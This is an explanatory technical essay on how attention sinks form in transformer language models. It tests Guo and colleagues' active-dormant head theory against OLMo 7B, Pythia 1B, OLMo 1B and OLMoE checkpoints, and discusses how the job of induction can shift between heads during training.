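Most heads in a large language model end up as attention sinks on at least some inputs. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, explain this with a toy task in which a head is useful only some of the time. Each character is usually drawn from the bigram statistics of a Shakespeare corpus. But after a "t", "e" or space, the next character repeats the one before that trigger, so "he" continues with "h".

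In a one-layer transformer, the MLP learned the bigrams and the attention head learned the copying. After the three trigger characters, the head attended to the character it had to copy. Everywhere else, its output would only have disturbed the MLP's correct prediction. Attention weights must sum to one, so the head could not turn its attention off. It attended to the start token instead, whose value vector had become so small that the head added almost nothing to the prediction.

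Guo and colleagues argue that two changes reinforce each other. A start token with a small value is a harmless place to attend, so attention to it grows. The more attention it receives, the more harm a large value would do, so the value shrinks. They prove each half separately, holding the other fixed. If α is the start token's attention score before the softmax, relative to the other tokens, its growth slows as

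dα/dt ∝ e^(−2α), which gives α(t) ≈ ½ log t.

The weight e^α then grows as the square root of training time, so the attention left for other tokens shrinks tenfold only when training runs a hundred times as long. The sink therefore keeps strengthening long after the loss has levelled off, as it did in the toy runs.

The group compared this with OLMo 7B, using checkpoints every 500 steps up to step 10,000 and at wider intervals after that. They measured layer 24 on one prompt, "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." The first word and the full stop both acted as attention sinks.

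| Prediction | Source of the prediction | Result in OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The sink's attention score grows logarithmically | Theorem and toy runs | Inconclusive, though roughly logarithmic between steps 10,000 and 100,000 |
| The sink's value vector shrinks steadily | Theorem and toy runs | Consistent |
| Different tokens give the sink nearly the same score | Theorem and toy runs | Consistent |
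| The sink's residual-stream vector grows linearly | Toy runs only | Consistent |

These results make Guo and colleagues' account one of the better-tested toy theories, because the comparison covers how the quantities change as well as the final pattern. But it covers only one layer and one very short prompt. In a text of about eight tokens, the sinks would receive a quarter or more of the attention even if it were spread evenly. Repeating the measurement on long passages and in every layer would take little compute.

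### Sinks in Xu's three models

Xu counted the share of heads that were most selective for the first token.

| Model | Early share | Intermediate share | Share at the end | Half of all heads by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 11% at 6 billion tokens | 46% at 80 billion | 58% | 300 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 0% at 23 billion | 7% at 117 billion | 81% | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 4% at 20 billion | 42% at 104 billion | 76% | 419 billion |

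In OLMo 1B, half the heads had become sinks after 11 times as much training as induction heads took to form. In OLMoE, the figure was 21 times. This fits the toy runs, where attention to the start token began to rise as the copying error fell. But it compares the time for half of all heads to become sinks with the time for just three induction heads to form, and the first heads of each kind may have formed much closer together. In Pythia 1B and OLMoE, sinks were already present at the checkpoint used to date induction. For OLMo 1B, Xu reports the first sink at 10 billion tokens in the text, but the tables show none at 23 or 52 billion.

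The rate of growth gives a stricter test. With the other scores at zero, as in Guo and colleagues' theorem, selectivity for the first token equals e^α and should grow as the square root of training time. In OLMo 1B, the share of sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens, but selectivity should have risen only 1.5-fold over that period. For about 160 heads to cross Xu's threshold of 30 by the later checkpoint, all of them would have needed a selectivity between 20 and 30 at the earlier one. That is unlikely, so slow logarithmic growth in α is probably not the main cause of the jump. In Pythia 1B, the predicted rise between 6 and 80 billion tokens is 3.6-fold, which is easier to reconcile with that model's gradual increase in sinks.

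The theorem covers only the late stage of sink formation under plain gradient descent, and the jump may have happened earlier. Measuring the first-token scores of individual OLMo 1B heads between these two checkpoints would show whether the scores rose slowly together or suddenly.

The toy and real models differ more clearly in where sinks form. The one-layer toy model forms a sink in its only layer, but none of Xu's models had a sink in its first two layers at any checkpoint. The earliest sinks appeared in the middle layers. Guo and colleagues' deeper toy models come closer to this, because removing the first layer's output eliminated a sink in the middle layer.

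Their work on finished models also qualifies Xu's claims about heads that leave the induction circuit. One head in Meta's Llama 2 7B is a sink on Wikipedia text but active on computer code, and removing it clearly raises the loss only on code. Xu tested the former induction heads of Pythia 1B only on random tokens, which contain no code to process and no task to infer. Some of the heads that look unused may have become function-vector heads that are inactive on such input. Measuring their function-vector scores in the same model would show whether they have.

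### Toy assumptions that leave no room for turnover

The reduced models of Nichani and colleagues and of Reddy have one head for each role. If that head lost its pattern, no other head could replace it and the loss would rise, so gradient descent keeps it in place. A model with spare heads has more freedom. Suppose two heads contribute u and v to the same prediction, and the loss is

½(1 − u − v)² + kv.

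The term kv penalizes using the second head for induction when it could do something more valuable. If v starts at 1 and u at 0, gradient descent soon brings the total u + v to k/2 below 1. This small shortfall makes u rise and v fall at the same rate, k/2. If k is 0.02, induction moves from the second head to the first over about 100 units of time, while the total stays near 0.99 and the model's ability to do induction hardly changes.

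This example needs a second head and a second use for one of the heads. Nichani and colleagues' task has only one use for attention, so even with spare heads, there would be no reason for that job to move from one head to another. The toy models of Guo and colleagues and of Singh and colleagues allow for change because each gives the network more than one way to make a prediction.

Toy studies also usually draw their training data from one fixed distribution. This matters less for Pythia because, as long as its mix of text stayed roughly constant, a change in the data cannot explain why its heads changed. Other uses for a head can still become more or less valuable as the rest of the network learns. A researcher could test this by restarting Pythia 1B from step 3,000 with the weights of its five early induction heads frozen. If the final loss were higher than in an ordinary restart, the model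 benefited from using those heads for something else. If it were about the same, much of the turnover may be drift between heads that perform induction equally well.
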